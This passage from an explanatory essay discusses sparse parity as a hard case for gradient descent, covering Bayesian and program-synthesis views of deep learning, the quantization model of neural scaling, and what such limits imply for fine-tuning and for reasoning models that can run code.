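Parity matters outside the laboratory because it may show what ordinary training misses. Sparse parity without noise is a counterexample to the optimistic view that deep learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs every possible rule by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. A Bayesian learner that considered all ten-bit parities on 100 bits would settle on S after about 51 examples, but ordinary training doesn't, because no partial version of the rule lowers the error.

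If real tasks include rules of this kind, networks must either miss them or learn them indirectly, perhaps by first learning the parts from easier examples and related tasks. But a language model that builds a skill from whichever parts are easy to learn may solve a problem with a less efficient method than the best one that fits its training data.

The argument holds only if the network starts with ordinary weights or its updates carry no usable information about single examples, because Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks learn noiseless parities. k must also be large, since ordinary networks learn parities of three or four bits.

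Sparse parity may be too unusual a problem to show much about large language models. Biased inputs, easier terms in the label or written intermediate steps can each make parity easier to learn by gradient descent, and plain sparse parity has none of them. Words in a text are far from uniform and independent, and texts often include the reasoning behind a conclusion.

The other tasks in Singhal and colleagues' experiments give some evidence for this reply. On 100-bit palindromes, where a classifier can improve its accuracy by comparing a few pairs of positions, a random forest reached 77.8% and a genetic algorithm 87.1%. Both methods were close to chance on the sparse parities. On five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and diabetes, the language model's programs scored within two percentage points of the best standard method, sometimes above it and sometimes below. If these datasets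 contained much parity-like structure, a method that solves clean parities perfectly might have had a clear advantage. The evidence is weak, though, because real labels are noisy and the language model may have missed any such structure too.

Some real rules resemble parity. The last digit of a credit card number is a check digit, which changes if any one of the other digits changes. A model could hardly infer that rule from a list of valid numbers by small improvements, but it can learn the rule from a textbook that states it. Long calculations cause a similar problem when the data contains only the answers, as with the seven-digit multiplications that Tsilivis and colleagues' network failed to learn. Human reasoning may also include long sequences of steps that never appear in text. The parity experiments can't show how much of the training data for language models is like this, which would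 have to be measured separately.

### Gradient descent as a search for programs

Another view of deep learning is that training is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for a program that explains the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can carry it out. On this view, gradient descent finds some of the same simple programs by a different method. The best evidence comes from networks whose workings researchers have decoded. Small transformers trained on modular addition, for example, place the numbers on a circle and add them as angles. Image classifiers combine edge detectors into shape detectors, and those into detectors for objects such as wheels and cars.

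Sparse parity limits how far this view applies. A program for a ten-bit parity is about 100 characters long, and an ideal learner that preferred short programs would choose it over a table of 100,000 memorised labels. The transformer with 75 million parameters memorised the labels instead. Training can therefore find a short program only if gradient descent can reach it through a series of weight settings that each lower the error.

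Supporters of the program view can accept this. Gradient descent could be efficient because useful programs share parts, so a network that has learned a simple program is already close to a more complex one. Abbe and colleagues make a similar idea exact for functions of a few bits with their leap, the number of new bits that a network must add at once. No comparable measure exists for language, and nobody has defined exactly what it means for two programs to be close in the space of a network's weights.

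### Many small parities at once

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used parity to explain why the error of language models falls smoothly as they grow. In their multitask sparse parity, each string starts with control bits that identify its task. Each task has its own hidden set of a few positions in the rest of the string, and the label is the parity of the bits at those positions. Task frequencies follow a power law, so some tasks are much more common than others.

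A network learns each task abruptly, but the average error over all tasks falls smoothly because the jumps happen at different times. Suppose the i-th most common task has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). After a network has learned the N most common tasks, the share of examples that belong to the others is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If the number of tasks a network can hold is proportional to its size, the error is also roughly proportional to its size raised to the power −α. With α = 0.4, making a network ten times as large reduces its error by a factor of about 2.5.

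The error depends on the amount of data in a similar way. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each task, then D examples are enough for about D^(1/(1+α)) tasks, and the error is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.4, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 1.9.

These formulas assume that a model learns separate skills, that it has either learned each one or not, and that the skills' frequencies follow a power law. They also assume that the skills are about equally hard to find, so that frequency determines the order of learning. Small parities meet this last condition by design, because every task has the same number of relevant bits. If some tasks were ten-bit parities, the network would not learn them, however common they were.

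Such skills would be hard to notice in a language model because they would add a constant amount to the error, which would look the same as the error from text that no one can predict. A smooth scaling curve therefore can't show that training has found all the structure in the data. Skills in real text can also depend on one another, whereas learning one of these parities gives no information about the hidden set of another.

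### What follows for systems that reason and run code

A limit on learning S through weight updates does not limit which problems a trained model can solve. GPT-5-Thinking's training data almost certainly included explanations of Gaussian elimination and code that implements it, which made the method easier to learn than it would have been from labelled bit strings. When given a new parity, the model can apply the method without changing its weights.

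The limit affects what developers can expect from fine-tuning. If a rule depends on many inputs at once and the training data contain only its final results, more examples may only produce more memorisation. A system that can run code can instead find the rule by computation and keep it as a program. If the rule needs to be in the weights, the system could use the program to write out intermediate steps, which a network can learn from quickly.

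Reasoning and code help only when a feasible method exists and the model has some way to find it from the examples. GPT-5-Thinking with tools scored 50.1% on one of Singhal and colleagues' tasks, which used labels from SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. A program that computes the hash would be short, and a few examples would be enough to confirm it, but the strings and labels give no clue that a hash produced them.

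Noisy sparse parity with large n and k is difficult for a different reason. The search may take too much computation even if the model has identified exactly what kind of rule to look for. The conjecture that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(o(k)) time also covers any algorithm a language model might invent, so noise removes most of the advantage that reasoning has over training when the data are clean. A model could still find a faster algorithm consistent with the conjecture by reducing the constant that multiplies k in the exponent.
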